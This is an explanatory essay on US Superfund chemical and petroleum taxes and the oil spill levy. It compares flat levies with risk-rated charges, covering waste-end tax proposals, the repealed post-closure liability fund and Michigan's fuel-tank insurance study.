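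The tax on chemical feedstocks had some link to pollution, since most hazardous waste could be traced to them. But Fullerton observes that much of the contamination came from by-products that other firms made when they used the chemicals, and that its toxicity depended on what those firms did.

Some polluters pay hardly any Superfund tax. Probst and colleagues singled out mining as one of the industries especially affected by Superfund, yet the chemical tax exempts nearly all metal ores, even when mining them leaves heaps of contaminated rock. Fullerton and Tsang (1993), in *Environmental Costs Paid by the Polluter or the Beneficiary?*, found that the taxes did not raise the prices of the goods associated with the most pollution.

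The match between taxpayers and polluters was worst from 1987 to 1995, when banks and telephone companies were paying. The revived taxes fit better because they apply only to oil and chemicals, but they still tax firms for their industry's connection with a kind of waste, regardless of what each firm did. American officials came close to admitting this in the GATT case, when they described the taxes as mainly a way to raise revenue.

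### Do today's firms answer for yesterday's waste?

In June 1995, the Congressional Budget Office told Congress that it estimated about 70 per cent of the waste at non-federal sites on the National Priorities List dated from before 1981 and 95 per cent from before 1987 (Acton, *The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980*, 1995). These figures are rough because part of the calculation relied on a sample of 15 sites, but a broader EPA survey found that 72 per cent of sites had received no waste after 1986.

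A company founded in 2020 pays the chemical tax at the same rate as one that was filling drums with waste in 1960. Fullerton points out that even at the older company, the managers of that time have moved on and the shareholders have sold their shares.

A change of shareholders doesn't by itself excuse a company that dumped waste and still exists from paying for it. Companies remain bound by old debts and contracts when their shareholders change, and people who buy shares can allow for known liabilities in the price. This reasoning doesn't justify charging a company that entered the industry later.

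Fullerton and Tsang proposed looking instead at who gained. When factories saved money through cheap disposal, competition probably led them to pass much of the saving on to customers. A "beneficiary pays" principle would charge those customers through higher prices. The taxes do this loosely, but they raised prices by only a small fraction of what proper waste control would have cost. The same problem with time also applies, since someone who buys a plastic chair today may not have been born when the cheap ones were sold.

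### Does the cost stay with the industry?

If buyers paid 85 or 100 per cent of the tax, the polluters mostly did not bear its cost. The Senate committee of 1980 was counting on buyers paying, so that the cost would reach the firms that produced the waste. But those firms could pass it on again to their own customers.

The literal claim fails on its last requirement and is doubtful on the other two, but a weaker claim holds. PIRG's *On April 17th Taxpayers Will Pay To Clean Up After Polluters*, from a consumer campaign group, argues that the taxes move the cost from taxpayers to the industries "associated with contamination". This is right if "industries" includes their customers. Compared with funding cleanup through income tax, people who use a lot of oil and chemicals pay more and people who earn a lot pay less. During the long lapse in the taxes, the cost moved to general taxpayers, who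 paid more than $21 billion over 20 years according to *Taxpayers pay billions for industrial contamination cleanup* by News21, a student journalism project.

### The supporters' best argument and the industry's

The strongest argument for the taxes is that some firms that handle chemicals today will be bankrupt by the time their contamination is discovered. The Congressional Research Service records the view that such firms should contribute while they still can. Even small firms that the IRS never deals with contribute, because the tax is built into the price of what they buy.

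Any one firm contributes very little. A plating shop that uses ten tons of nickel a year pays at most $89 a year in tax through its supplier, or $2,670 over 30 years. If it then fails and leaves a $30 million cleanup, covering the cost would take the 30-year payments of more than 11,000 such shops. The argument works only if the tax pools money from a very large number of users, most of whom never leave a site that needs cleanup.

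A careful firm pays as much tax per ton as a careless one and gets no refund for its care, and the industry objects to this. It also argues that some firms pay twice, once through the tax and again when the EPA holds them liable for a site.

The complaint that chemical makers pay twice is hard to reconcile with the industry's own account of who bears the tax. If the makers pass the tax on to their customers, as the American Chemistry Council wrote, they pay only to clean up their own sites. A firm pays twice only to the extent that it cannot raise its prices to cover the tax.

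If chemical producers could not pass the tax on to their customers, foreign competition is the most likely reason. Before the taxes were revived, the American Chemistry Council warned in *Analysis of Reinstating Superfund Taxes on Chemicals* that foreign producers would gain an unfair advantage and American output would fall. The tax on imported substances and the exemption for exports remove much of that advantage, but only for listed products. A foreign plastic car part can still enter untaxed, while an American one is made with taxed ethylene. The tax is under 1 per cent of the chemical's price and a smaller share of the finished part's, so the disadvantage is real but slight.

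Oil companies have a weaker case for complaint because CERCLA largely excludes petroleum. PIRG describes that exclusion as part of the bargain that came with the oil tax, although oil companies still have to pay for spills under the Oil Pollution Act. Representative Earl Blumenauer of Oregon, who campaigned for the oil tax's return, called it a chance to "rebalance the scales", according to SEJ's *Inside The Push To Revive Industry Superfund Fees*.

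### Proposals to replace liability with taxes

If past polluters are gone or hard to identify, the government could pay for cleanup with a broad tax instead of looking for them. Several groups proposed versions of this in the early 1990s, partly because so much money was going to lawyers. The insurer American International Group wanted a 2 per cent surcharge on all commercial insurance premiums, in return for freeing companies from liability for past pollution. A narrower plan, the Environmental Insurance Resolution Fund, would have charged insurance companies a fee and used it to settle policyholders' claims over Superfund bills. Others suggested taxing car batteries or household rubbish, or paying the full cost from general revenue.

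Insurers had a particular grievance because they had priced policies in the 1960s and 1970s, before Congress created Superfund liability, and were now in court over whether those policies covered it.

By 1995 the main proposal was to end liability for legal dumping before a cutoff date, either December 1980 or the start of 1987. The CBO estimated that companies and insurers were spending about $900 million a year on transaction costs, the costs of arguing over who should pay. This was about 32 per cent of their Superfund spending. The government spent another $250 million to $300 million.

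The savings depended on how much of the old dumping had been illegal, because the proposals kept liability for illegal dumping. Researchers at Resources for the Future had found that illegal activity was the cause at 10 per cent of sites. EPA site managers thought it had definitely or probably played a part at 35 per cent. The CBO estimated the savings using both figures, and the table adds its private and federal savings together.

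| Cutoff and share of sites with illegal dumping | Annual cleanup costs lifted from companies | Annual saving in transaction costs | Annual gap for the government to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987, 10% | $1.6bn | $1.05bn | $1.6bn |
| 1987, 35% | $1.4bn–1.5bn | $0.68bn–0.78bn | $1.45bn–1.6bn |
| 1981, 10% | $1.2bn | $0.47bn–0.60bn | $1.3bn |
| 1981, 35% | $1.0bn–1.2bn | $0.23bn–0.42bn | $1.1bn–1.3bn |

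Two adjustments explain the gap in the top row. The CBO thought companies could clean up for 13 per cent less than the government, so work that cost them $1.6 billion would cost the EPA $1.6 billion / 0.87 = $1.84 billion. Subtracting $250 million of saved enforcement costs leaves about $1.6 billion.

In the most favourable case, cleanup itself would cost about $240 million more, which would reduce the country's net saving from $1.05 billion to roughly $800 million a year. In the least favourable case, with the 1981 cutoff and more illegal dumping, the extra cost of cleanup would use up much of the saving. The CBO warned that if illegal dumping was more common still, transaction costs could even rise, because the parties would dispute what the law had been in 1965.

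Acton stressed that the data were weak. Much of the legal spending comes early in a case, so studies of unfinished cleanups exaggerate its share of the total cost. To estimate what companies spent on cleanup, the CBO raised the EPA's figures by 50 per cent, reasoning that the agency's own projects had overrun by that much. Critics disputed this.

Congress would have had to double the Superfund taxes, which the Treasury expected to raise $1.58 billion in 1995, to fill a gap of $1.6 billion. Industrial Economics had estimated that doubling the corporate tax would raise about $600 million, doubling the petroleum tax another $600 million, and raising every chemical rate to 2 per cent of the price about $382 million. Together, the three increases would have almost filled the gap.

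Fully reimbursing the companies that had already paid could have cost up to $13.5 billion under a 1987 cutoff. Refusing to reimburse them would have favored companies that had resisted the EPA over those that had cooperated, and the CBO thought this might encourage firms to resist the next time Congress passed an unpopular rule.

Congress left liability for old sites in place and let the taxes expire at the end of the year, close to the opposite of what the reformers wanted.

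### Vermont and New York bill companies for past emissions

Vermont and New York have since borrowed the Superfund name for laws that work very differently from the Superfund taxes. Vermont's law, enacted in May 2024, and New York's, signed that December, charge fossil fuel companies for the damage climate change does in the state. Both apply to companies whose products caused more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions over a period starting in 1995 in Vermont and 2000 in New York. Each company's bill depends on its share of the emissions. New York set the total at $75 billion over 25 years, while Vermont told its treasurer to calculate what climate change had cost the state.

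These laws come much closer than the petroleum tax to the literal meaning of "polluter pays", because they charge particular companies for the harm their own products caused. A company that entered the business last year owes nothing under them, but it pays the petroleum tax on the oil it refines.

A bill for past emissions is also more likely than a tax on each barrel to fall on the companies the law charges. A per-barrel tax raises the cost of selling another barrel, so it pushes up the price. A bill for past emissions stays the same however much a company sells now, and if the company raised its prices to recover the money, competitors with a smaller bill or none could undercut it. Shareholders would probably bear most of the cost, although today's shareholders are not the people who owned the companies in 1995. Drivers would notice little unless the bills were large enough to put companies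 out of business or discourage them from investing.

This precision has led to litigation that the excise taxes avoid. The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute sued Vermont in December 2024, a group of 22 states led by West Virginia sued New York in February 2025, and the Justice Department sued both states in May 2025. The challengers argue that federal law governs emissions that cross state and national borders, and that a state may not penalize companies for selling a legal product worldwide. At the end of 2025, the federal courts had not yet decided whether either law was valid.

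## Why the rates ignore each firm's own risk

Vermont and New York bill each fossil fuel company for its own past emissions. The federal excise taxes don't distinguish between firms in this way, although Congress considered taxes that would reflect danger. It ordered a study of them in the 1980 law and spent much of the next six years arguing about them.

### What makes a charge risk-rated

A risk-rated charge follows the expected harm of the firm that pays it. If a firm has a probability *p* of causing harm in a given year, and the harm would cost *H* on average, then

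risk-rated charge = *k* × *p* × *H*,

where *k* is the same for every firm. If *k* is 1, each firm pays its full expected harm. Neither *p* nor *H* enters the chemical tax, which depends only on the chemical and the tonnage.

Suppose two plants each sell 100,000 tons of chlorine a year. The first has a 1 per cent chance each year of a release that would cost $50 million, so its expected harm is $500,000 a year. The second has better valves, which reduce the chance to 0.1 per cent and the expected harm to $50,000. Under a risk-rated charge with *k* at 1, the first plant would owe ten times as much as the second, but under the chemical tax, at $5.40 a ton, each owes $540,000.

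One way to test whether a charge reflects a firm's own risk is to check whether the firm would pay less if it became safer while producing the same amount. A tax can fail this test even if its rates vary by substance. A firm can cut its chemical tax by switching from chlorine to a chemical with a lower rate, but not by handling its chlorine more carefully.

Waste-end taxes, which apply to hazardous waste when a firm generates or disposes of it, come closer to reflecting each firm's own risk. At least 11 states had used one by 1984. GAO's *State Experiences With Taxes on Generators or Disposers of Hazardous Waste* (1984) examined three states whose taxes on generators differed in design.

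| Charge | What sets the bill | How a firm can pay less for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Federal chemical tax | Chemical and tonnage | It cannot |
| New Hampshire waste tax, $36 a ton | Tons of waste | Produce less waste or recycle it |
| New York waste tax, $2 to $12 a ton | Tons of waste and how the firm disposes of it | Also burn waste on site instead of burying it |
| California waste tax, $0.09 to $18.58 a ton in 1982 | Tons of waste put in or on land, and type of waste | Also produce less hazardous waste |
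| Risk-rated charge | The firm's own expected harm | Anything that makes harm less likely or less costly |

Even the graded taxes in New York and California did not fully reflect each firm's own risk. A firm that used a well-built landfill paid the same rate as one that sent identical waste to a landfill with a torn liner.

### What Congress asked for in 1980

The 1980 law told the president to report within four years on whether a different set of taxes would be feasible and desirable. *42 USC 9651* lists the factors to consider, including "the likelihood of a release of a hazardous substance" and the degree of hazard, which correspond closely to *p* and *H*. Congress also wanted to know how much paperwork there would be and how far the taxes fell on the parties that created the problem.

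The EPA finished the study in December 1984. Carlson and Bausell (1987) report in *Financing Superfund* that the EPA found the taxed feedstocks did not clearly match the wastes at Superfund sites.

By then the government had been collecting the flat taxes for more than three years. The Senate committee's main recorded reason for them in 1980 was that they would be easier to administer, since far fewer firms make feedstocks than produce waste. About 600 firms paid the taxes, and ten large chemical and petroleum companies paid almost half the total.

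This is a good reason to tax feedstocks, but not to charge every feedstock maker the same rate. Assessing the risk of 600 firms would have been far easier than assessing every waste producer, and inspecting ten would have covered half the revenue. But most of the 600 were the wrong firms to assess, and by taxing feedstocks instead of waste, Congress gave up the chance to set risk-based rates for many of the firms whose waste ended up in dumps.

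The administrative case against a waste tax had also weakened by 1984. Federal waste rules then covered about 49,000 generators, far fewer than the 260,000 firms the committee had expected a waste tax to reach. Only 7,500 facilities treated, stored or disposed of the waste. California had taxed disposal facilities since 1974 and had missed its revenue target only once, in 1983. Some facilities under-reported their waste or reported none, but this largely stopped after the state's tax board took over collection in 1981.

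The other reason on record from this period is that liability was supposed to make firms careful, as an EPA official told senators in 1979. State officials later gave this some support. The head of New York's hazardous site bureau told GAO that generators who had changed how they disposed of waste had probably done so because of federal liability and the cost of new landfill rules, not the state's tax. But liability does little to deter firms that cannot be made to pay, and those firms leave many of the bills that the funds have to pay. The argument is therefore strongest for large companies, which have the least need for a risk-rated charge.

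### The waste-end taxes that nearly passed

By February 1984, members of Congress had introduced six bills to replace or supplement the feedstock tax with a tax on waste. Some would have required the EPA to rank wastes by hazard and taxed the most hazardous at higher rates. That August the House voted 323 to 33 for a Superfund bill whose stated aims included a tax on burying hazardous substances, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 831* (1984). The bill did not become law.

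The idea also had wide support the following year. The Reagan administration proposed its own waste-end tax, and the House passed a $10.3 billion plan that combined feedstock taxes, waste-end taxes and general revenue, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1986). Even the Heritage Foundation's *The Many Hazards of a Mega-Superfund* found problems with the administration's waste tax but preferred it to the broad tax on manufacturers that the Senate Finance Committee wanted.

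The Senate Finance Committee decided in May 1985 to study a waste tax before enacting one. It worried about poor records, unstable revenue and illegal dumping. It also thought a waste tax might harm exporters, because it could make up a larger share of their production costs than the feedstock tax did.

The committee was right that the waste data were poor. New Hampshire had expected to tax 74,000 tons of waste a year but found fewer than 9,000. It had relied on a 1977 survey that defined hazardous waste vaguely, so firms had reported much that was not hazardous. New York expected $10 million a year but collected about $3 million, and it had no documents to show where the forecast came from.

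National figures were little better. The CBO estimated that industry pumped 67 million metric tons of liquid waste into underground wells in 1983, while EPA surveys put the amount at 32 million in 1981 and later at 44 million (Carol and Rubin, 1985, *Hazardous Waste Generation, Management, and Expected Waste-End Tax Revenues*). With such different estimates of the total, officials could hardly have estimated each firm's chance of a leak.

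Poor records were a good reason not to attempt full risk rating in 1985, but a weaker reason to reject the cruder risk classes that New York and California already used. A waste tax would also have improved the records. Carol and Rubin thought an effective one would almost certainly make industry monitor and report its waste better. Poor records in 1985 cannot explain why Congress kept the flat design when it revived the chemical tax in 2021, after decades of federal reporting on hazardous waste.

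A waste tax is an unstable source of revenue because it raises less money when it succeeds in reducing waste. The CBO compared a graded tax with a flat one, using a low case in which industry cut its waste and a high case in which it did not.

| Waste tax (1983 dollars) | Revenue in 1986 | Revenue in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Graded, $5 to $25 a metric ton | $1,032m–$1,622m | $441m–$956m |
| Flat, $5 a metric ton | $898m–$1,181m | $853m–$1,216m |

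Revenue from the graded tax would fall by 57 per cent in the low case and 41 per cent in the high case because firms would switch to disposal methods with lower rates. Revenue from the flat waste tax would hold steady because firms would have no reason to switch.

Raising steady revenue therefore conflicts with encouraging safer behaviour, though governments can reduce the conflict by raising rates as the amount of waste falls. California set its rates each year after counting the waste. When reported waste fell from 3.5 million tons to 2.5 million, the state raised its standard rate from $6.52 to $9.29. The tax still fell $1.8 million short that year, which an official blamed on firms that had reported their waste in the wrong units or category.

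The more a government charges for proper disposal, the more a firm saves by dumping its waste illegally. At 1982 prices, putting a metric ton of loose waste in a landfill cost $33 to $83. One House bill would have added about $96 for the most hazardous kinds, more than doubling the highest price and almost quadrupling the lowest. The New York official thought the state's top rate of $12 was too low to cause dumping but that a federal rate of $75 probably would.

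Carol and Rubin answered that Congress had already raised disposal costs, sometimes dramatically, in its 1984 amendments to the waste law. The amendments banned some kinds of land disposal, which worked like an infinite tax. Carol and Rubin also argued that the government would have to police dumping anyway, and that the same inspections could catch tax evaders. Shared inspections would limit the cost of enforcement, but a waste tax would still make dumping more tempting by adding to what a dumper saves. Nobody can avoid the feedstock tax by dumping, because the chemical maker pays it before any waste exists.

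In April 1986, House and Senate negotiators had still not agreed on how to finance Superfund. The law Congress passed that October contained no new waste-end tax and instead raised much of the extra money from the corporate environmental tax.

### Two reasons that came later

The economists Carlson and Bausell also argued that a flat tax gives firms little to sue over, because the law states who pays and how much. If a firm pays more when officials classify its waste as highly hazardous, it has a reason to challenge the classification or the test behind it, and that reason grows stronger as the rate rises.

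In California, officials decided that some oil companies' waste was less hazardous than they had first believed and cut the tax rate on it from $6.52 a ton to $0.98. They did not raise other rates to compensate, and the tax fell $800,000 short of its $10 million target. If officials had rated each firm separately, every payer could have sought a similar reclassification.

Flat taxes also cause disputes, such as the long argument over oil-sands crude. But a ruling on what counts as crude oil applies to every importer, while a ruling on one firm's safety applies only to that firm, and perhaps only until its next inspection. The prospect of disputes is a fair reason to use a few broad classes with clear tests, but it does not show that a single class is best.

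The other argument is that no tax could deter dumping that had already happened. That was true of much of the harm in 1980, but a tax could still have deterred a substantial part. By Acton's estimate, firms dumped about 30 per cent of the waste at non-federal priority sites after Congress had designed the tax. EPA managers reported waste from after 1979 at 48 per cent of the sites. In 1985 the Finance Committee worried that continuing disposal would create new Superfund sites.

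Old harm does help to explain why Congress cared so much about steady revenue. If a fund pays only for future accidents and charges each firm its expected harm, then in an average year

revenue = expected cost = the sum of *p* × *H* over all firms.

A tax based on each firm's risk would raise less money as firms became safer. This would have been a problem for Superfund, because safer practices today don't reduce the cost of cleaning up a dump from the 1950s. It would have mattered much less for the oil spill fund, which was meant mainly for future spills, because safer tankers would also have reduced the fund's costs.

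### The Post-closure Liability Trust Fund

The 1980 law also created the Post-closure Liability Trust Fund, which had its own tax. From October 1983, the owner or operator of a hazardous waste disposal site owed $2.13 for each dry ton of waste that would stay in the ground after the site closed. In return, the fund would eventually take over the site's legal liability.

To qualify, the operator had to follow the federal rules, close the site properly and monitor it for up to five years. If monitoring showed no substantial likelihood of a leak, liability would pass to the fund 90 days after the operator gave notice. The fund would then have to pay any later cleanup costs and damages, including compensation for people who fell ill.

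This scheme was much closer to insurance than Superfund was, because the companies that paid the tax were themselves covered. The Senate Finance Committee described the tax as "in lieu of an insurance premium". But the rate was flat, and the scheme took account of risk only in its entry conditions, so a site that barely met them paid the same rate as one built to last for centuries.

A flat rate does more damage in a scheme like this, where the fund takes over liability after a site closes, than in Superfund. Suppose an operator could spend $2 million on a thicker liner that would prevent a $40 million leak 30 years after closure. An operator that expects to stay in business and remain liable has some reason to pay for the liner. But if the fund will have taken over the liability by then, the liner saves the operator nothing, because its tax bill stays the same. The committee feared that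 the transfer would weaken incentives to build durable sites.

It had other objections:

- **Unlimited claims.** State law would help decide what victims could recover, and states could change it. The committee thought a few releases might exhaust the fund.
- **A subsidy for burial.** Cheap cover for disposal sites made burying waste more attractive than treating it.
- **Cover without payment.** A storage site paid no tax, but it could become a disposal site just before closing and hand over its liability.
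- **Payment without cover.** A site with a temporary permit might pay for years, never receive a final one and so never qualify.
- **Firms left out.** The companies that had generated and hauled the waste remained liable.

The tax also raised little money relative to what the fund had promised. By September 1984 it had brought in less than $5.9 million. Congress had set collection to pause when the balance reached $200 million, which would have taken about 34 years at that pace. The fund had not taken over any sites by the committee's May 1985 report.

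The committee proposed ending the tax in October 1985 and moving the balance to Superfund. Congress went further, repealing the scheme on 17 October 1986 retroactively to 1 October 1983, when the tax began, and letting companies claim refunds, according to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*.

Congress anticipated part of the pricing problem. In the 1980 law, it asked the EPA to recommend rates for certain additional wastes based on their quantity and potential danger. But these rates would have varied by waste, not by site, so an operator who bought a better liner would not have paid a lower rate. The scheme never used risk rating, so its failure is weak evidence against that approach.

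### Tankers were easier to rate

Officials could have sorted oil tankers by risk in 1990, even if waste sites were harder to sort. The Oil Pollution Act required new tankers to have double hulls, an inner and an outer skin with a space between them. It also set a timetable for retiring single-hulled tankers, like the Exxon Valdez, based on their size and age. To enforce the Act, which also opened the oil fund for use, the government had to know each ship's hull type, tonnage and age.

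Officials could observe other risk factors too. Shipping papers showed which vessel had carried a cargo and where it landed, so the rate could have been higher for routes through narrow or icy waters. Federal law already required spillers to report, so officials had a record of past spills.

Spill history would have been the least reliable guide to a single ship's risk, because serious spills are rare. A tanker with a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious spill each year has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after 20 years. A tanker with four times that annual risk still has a 67 per cent chance. The records of whole fleets, or of small spills, would have been more informative.

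Refiners and importers paid the oil spill tax, not shipowners, which complicates tying the rate to risk. But an importer can usually choose its ship, or at least find out which one will carry its oil. Suppose the tax had been 3 cents a barrel for oil in a modern double-hulled tanker and 8 cents for oil in an old single-hulled one, instead of 5 cents for both. An importer would have owed $30,000 on a million-barrel cargo in the first ship and $80,000 in the second. Oil that arrived by pipeline would have needed its own ratings, based perhaps on the pipe's age and inspections.

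Convenience is a more likely reason for the flat oil spill tax than the difficulty of measuring risk, which cannot explain it alone. Refiners and importers were already paying the Superfund petroleum tax on the same barrels, so the government could add a few cents at almost no extra cost. Congress also addressed dangerous ships directly by requiring double hulls, which may have made a risk-based tax seem unnecessary, although that requirement doesn't distinguish well-run double-hulled tankers from badly run ones.

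The flat tax also misses some ships altogether. The oil fund can pay part of the cost when a container ship spills its own fuel, because the act covers any kind of oil, as the Congressional Research Service notes. But the tax did not apply to the ship or its voyage. At most, its owner contributed through the price of fuel bought in the United States, and a ship that refueled abroad could have used American ports for years without contributing anything.

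## What a flat levy does to a firm's reasons to prevent accidents

A firm that makes its oil shipments safer owes the same oil spill tax as before. Suppose two oil importers, one careful and one careless, each handle 10 million barrels a year. At 9 cents a barrel, the rate until the tax expired, each owes $900,000. An accident at either firm would do $100 million more harm than the firm could pay for. The chance of such an accident each year is 1 in 1,000 for the careful importer and 1 in 100 for the careless one. The careless importer could become as safe as the careful one by spending $400,000 a year on better equipment and training.

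| | Careful importer | Careless importer | Careless importer after the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident each year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected harm the firm cannot pay for | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Flat levy | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Risk-rated charge | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

The precaution would prevent $900,000 of expected harm a year, more than twice its cost, but it would not reduce the importer's levy. Under a risk-rated charge equal to the expected unpaid harm, the importer's bill would drop by $900,000, leaving it $500,000 a year better off after paying for the precaution.

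Liability gives the careless importer some reason to act, because an accident would also cost it everything it owns. If it has $20 million, the precaution reduces its own expected loss by

(0.01 − 0.001) × $20 million = $180,000 a year,

which is less than half of what the precaution costs. An importer with more than about $44 million to lose would buy the precaution out of fear of liability alone, with or without a levy.

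For the importer with $20 million, a risk-rated charge only has to make up the missing $220,000, so officials would not need to measure the risk precisely. A rough discount equal to a quarter of the harm prevented, or $225,000, would be enough.

### Less oil or more care

A tax can reduce accidents by making firms do less of something dangerous or do it more carefully. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) illustrates the difference with driving. The miles a person drives are the activity level, and the caution they take on each mile is the care level. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.) For an oil importer, activity is the number of barrels it imports, and care is anything that changes the risk per barrel.

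The importer's yearly cost, apart from the oil itself, is

*t* × *Q* + *C* + *p* × min(*A*, *H*),

where *t* is the levy per barrel, *Q* the number of barrels and *C* the spending on care. The last term is the expected liability of a firm with assets *A* that has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*. More care raises *C* and lowers *p*, but it doesn't change *t* × *Q*. For a given number of barrels, the cheapest level of care is therefore the same whether the levy is 9 cents or nothing. A firm so short of cash that it pays the levy out of its maintenance budget would be an exception, and the levy would make that firm less safe.

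The levy can still reduce accidents by reducing *Q*, but the effect is tiny. At $85 a barrel, a tax of 9 cents raises the price by about 0.11 per cent if buyers bear all of it. With a demand elasticity of −0.3, they would buy about 0.03 per cent less oil, or roughly 1.7 million of the 5.5 billion barrels taxed each year. If accidents fell in proportion, the two importers' combined expected harm of $1.1 million a year would fall by about $350. Demand responds more over several years, but even an elasticity of −1 would reduce consumption by only a tenth of a per cent.

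The petroleum tax, at 18 cents, has about twice this effect. The chemical tax could have a slightly larger effect, but by the American Chemistry Council's figures it would still reduce sales by less than 0.4 per cent. At the Council's elasticity of 0.36, xylene sales would have fallen by only about 1.5 per cent even in 1991, when the tax reached 4.3 per cent of the price.

Lower sales of a chemical reduce pollution only if waste also falls. A plating shop that buys 1 per cent less nickel may still keep the same leaking drums in its yard.

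### When a fund can weaken care

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else bears part of their loss, an effect called moral hazard. A cleanup fund can have the same effect if it pays bills that a firm would otherwise have to pay.

Suppose the careless importer has $60 million instead of $20 million. The precaution now reduces its expected liability by $540,000 a year, so the importer buys it. But if a fund paid for the accident and the government recovered only 40 per cent of what the importer could afford, the precaution would save the importer $216,000 a year, and the importer would stop buying it. The government would have to recover at least 74 per cent for the precaution to be worth its cost.

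Cost recovery therefore preserves a firm's reason to be careful, provided the government collects from the firms that can pay. The EPA's overall recovery rate of 40 per cent covers both solvent and insolvent firms, so it does not show how well the government collects from the solvent ones.

Even without the fund, a firm would not pay for harm beyond its assets, or a tanker owner for harm above its liability limit, so the fund does not change how much care they take to prevent that harm. The liability limit itself reduces care, though, and the fund may have made Congress more willing to grant one.

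A fund could also indirectly weaken a firm's reasons to prevent accidents. A town beside a risky pipeline has less reason to press for better maintenance if it expects the fund to cover its losses. Banks may worry less about lending to a badly run firm if they expect the government to step in after an accident. Trout calls the distortion that arises when a firm expects a bailout or subsidy to limit its losses "charity hazard". The government does not promise to rescue polluters through either federal fund, so this effect is probably weak.

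### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The closest real-world comparison of flat and risk-rated charges comes from underground fuel tanks, most of them at petrol stations. Steel tanks corrode, and a leak can reach drinking water. In 1988 the EPA required owners to show they could pay for leaks, generally by having at least $1 million of cover from a private insurer or a state fund. Many owners were small businesses, and a serious cleanup could cost more than their station would ever earn.

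Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up almost identical state funds in 1988 and 1989, financed mainly by flat taxes on motor fuel. Michigan's tax was seven eighths of a cent per gallon, or about 37 cents a barrel, four times the final oil spill tax. Tank owners also paid a registration fee, typically $100 a tank, regardless of the tank's age or condition.

By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to study leaks from about 236,000 tanks in the three states between 1990 and 2003.

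Private insurers charged according to risk. In 2004 one large insurer's basic yearly premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10 to 20 per cent. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early. Yin and his co-authors estimated that doing so would cost the owner about $2,700, mostly in interest, so the owner would save money overall.

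| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, which switched to private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 (61%) |
| Illinois, which kept its state fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 (46%) |
| Indiana, which kept its state fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 (49%) |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But they fell by 1.53 more per 100 sites in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23 per cent of Michigan's starting rate. Across about 26,000 sites over eight years, that is roughly 3,200 fewer leaks. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000, the saving is about $400 million.

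This estimate assumes that without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. A drop of the same percentage as in the other two states would have left Michigan's rate at about 3.3 to 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. On that assumption, the switch prevented roughly 1,600 to 2,000 leaks, still a large effect.

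About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from differences in which stations closed. Michigan stations did not close faster overall, but the ones that closed had been more likely to leak. The other half came from stations that stayed open throughout, where leaks fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. These Michigan stations cut their number of tanks by 16 per cent and, unlike those in the other states, did not accumulate more tanks over 20 years old. They therefore reduced both their activity and the risk from each remaining tank. Yin and his co-authors had no records of maintenance or equipment at individual stations, so they inferred the extra care from the leaks and the ages of the tanks.

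Almost every owner used a state fund while one was available, so the result is unlikely to reflect careful owners choosing private insurance and careless ones choosing the fund. This kind of self-selection often biases similar comparisons.

The switch to private insurance may not have caused the whole improvement, since only one state, Michigan, switched. Michigan also changed its liability and cleanup rules in 1995 and 1996, according to the Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board's *The Report* (2013). It replaced strict liability with liability based on who had caused the leak, and it began basing cleanup standards on the risk at each site. Either change could have affected how many leaks owners found and reported.

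The fund's financial trouble may also have distorted the figures. In 1992 its administrator told owners that the fund would stop accepting claims after 90 days, but the legislature extended the fuel charge and the fund continued. The warning gave owners a reason to look for leaks while the state would still pay. If many did so, their searches raised Michigan's early leak rate and lowered its later one, which would exaggerate the benefit of private insurance.

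Privately insured owners might also hide leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and his co-authors thought this unlikely to explain the result, because owners risked fines of $11,000 a day and the loss of their coverage, and buyers normally tested the ground before taking over a station. EPA officials also told the researchers there was no evidence of a difference in reporting.

In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) also found that insurance reduced releases from fuel tanks. They argue that fines fail when a small firm can escape them through bankruptcy, and that safety rules fail when regulators cannot monitor every firm. With compulsory insurance, the regulator only has to check that each firm has a policy, while the insurer judges the risk with its own money at stake. The two studies are not fully independent, since they share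 two authors and concern the same kind of tank.

### What fuel tanks can show about the federal taxes

The Michigan result is good evidence that firms respond when the price of their insurance depends on their own risk. It is much weaker evidence that the federal taxes make firms careless, because the state funds paid most of the cleanup bill when a station owner's tank leaked, while a chemical maker that pays Superfund taxes remains liable for its own leaks.

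When Michigan closed its fund, it therefore replaced nearly free cover with cover priced according to risk. The end of nearly free cover and the start of risk-based pricing would both encourage care, and the data cannot show how much each contributed. Insurers also refused to cover the worst tanks, which may account for some of the improvement. State funds were more lenient. An EPA official told Yin and his co-authors that the funds sometimes paid owners who had broken the technical rules, partly because owners and legislators regarded cleanup money as an entitlement.

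Michigan later gave more weight to making sure that cleanup was paid for than to making firms careful. In 2013 its advisory board, which had several members from the petroleum industry, concluded that private insurance was not the best way to provide reliable protection against leaks. It recommended a new state programme, arguing that the remaining tanks were fewer and safer than those the old fund had covered. The Michigan Legislature's *Underground Storage Tanks S.B. 791* describes the law that followed in December 2014, which kept the flat charge of seven eighths of a cent per gallon.

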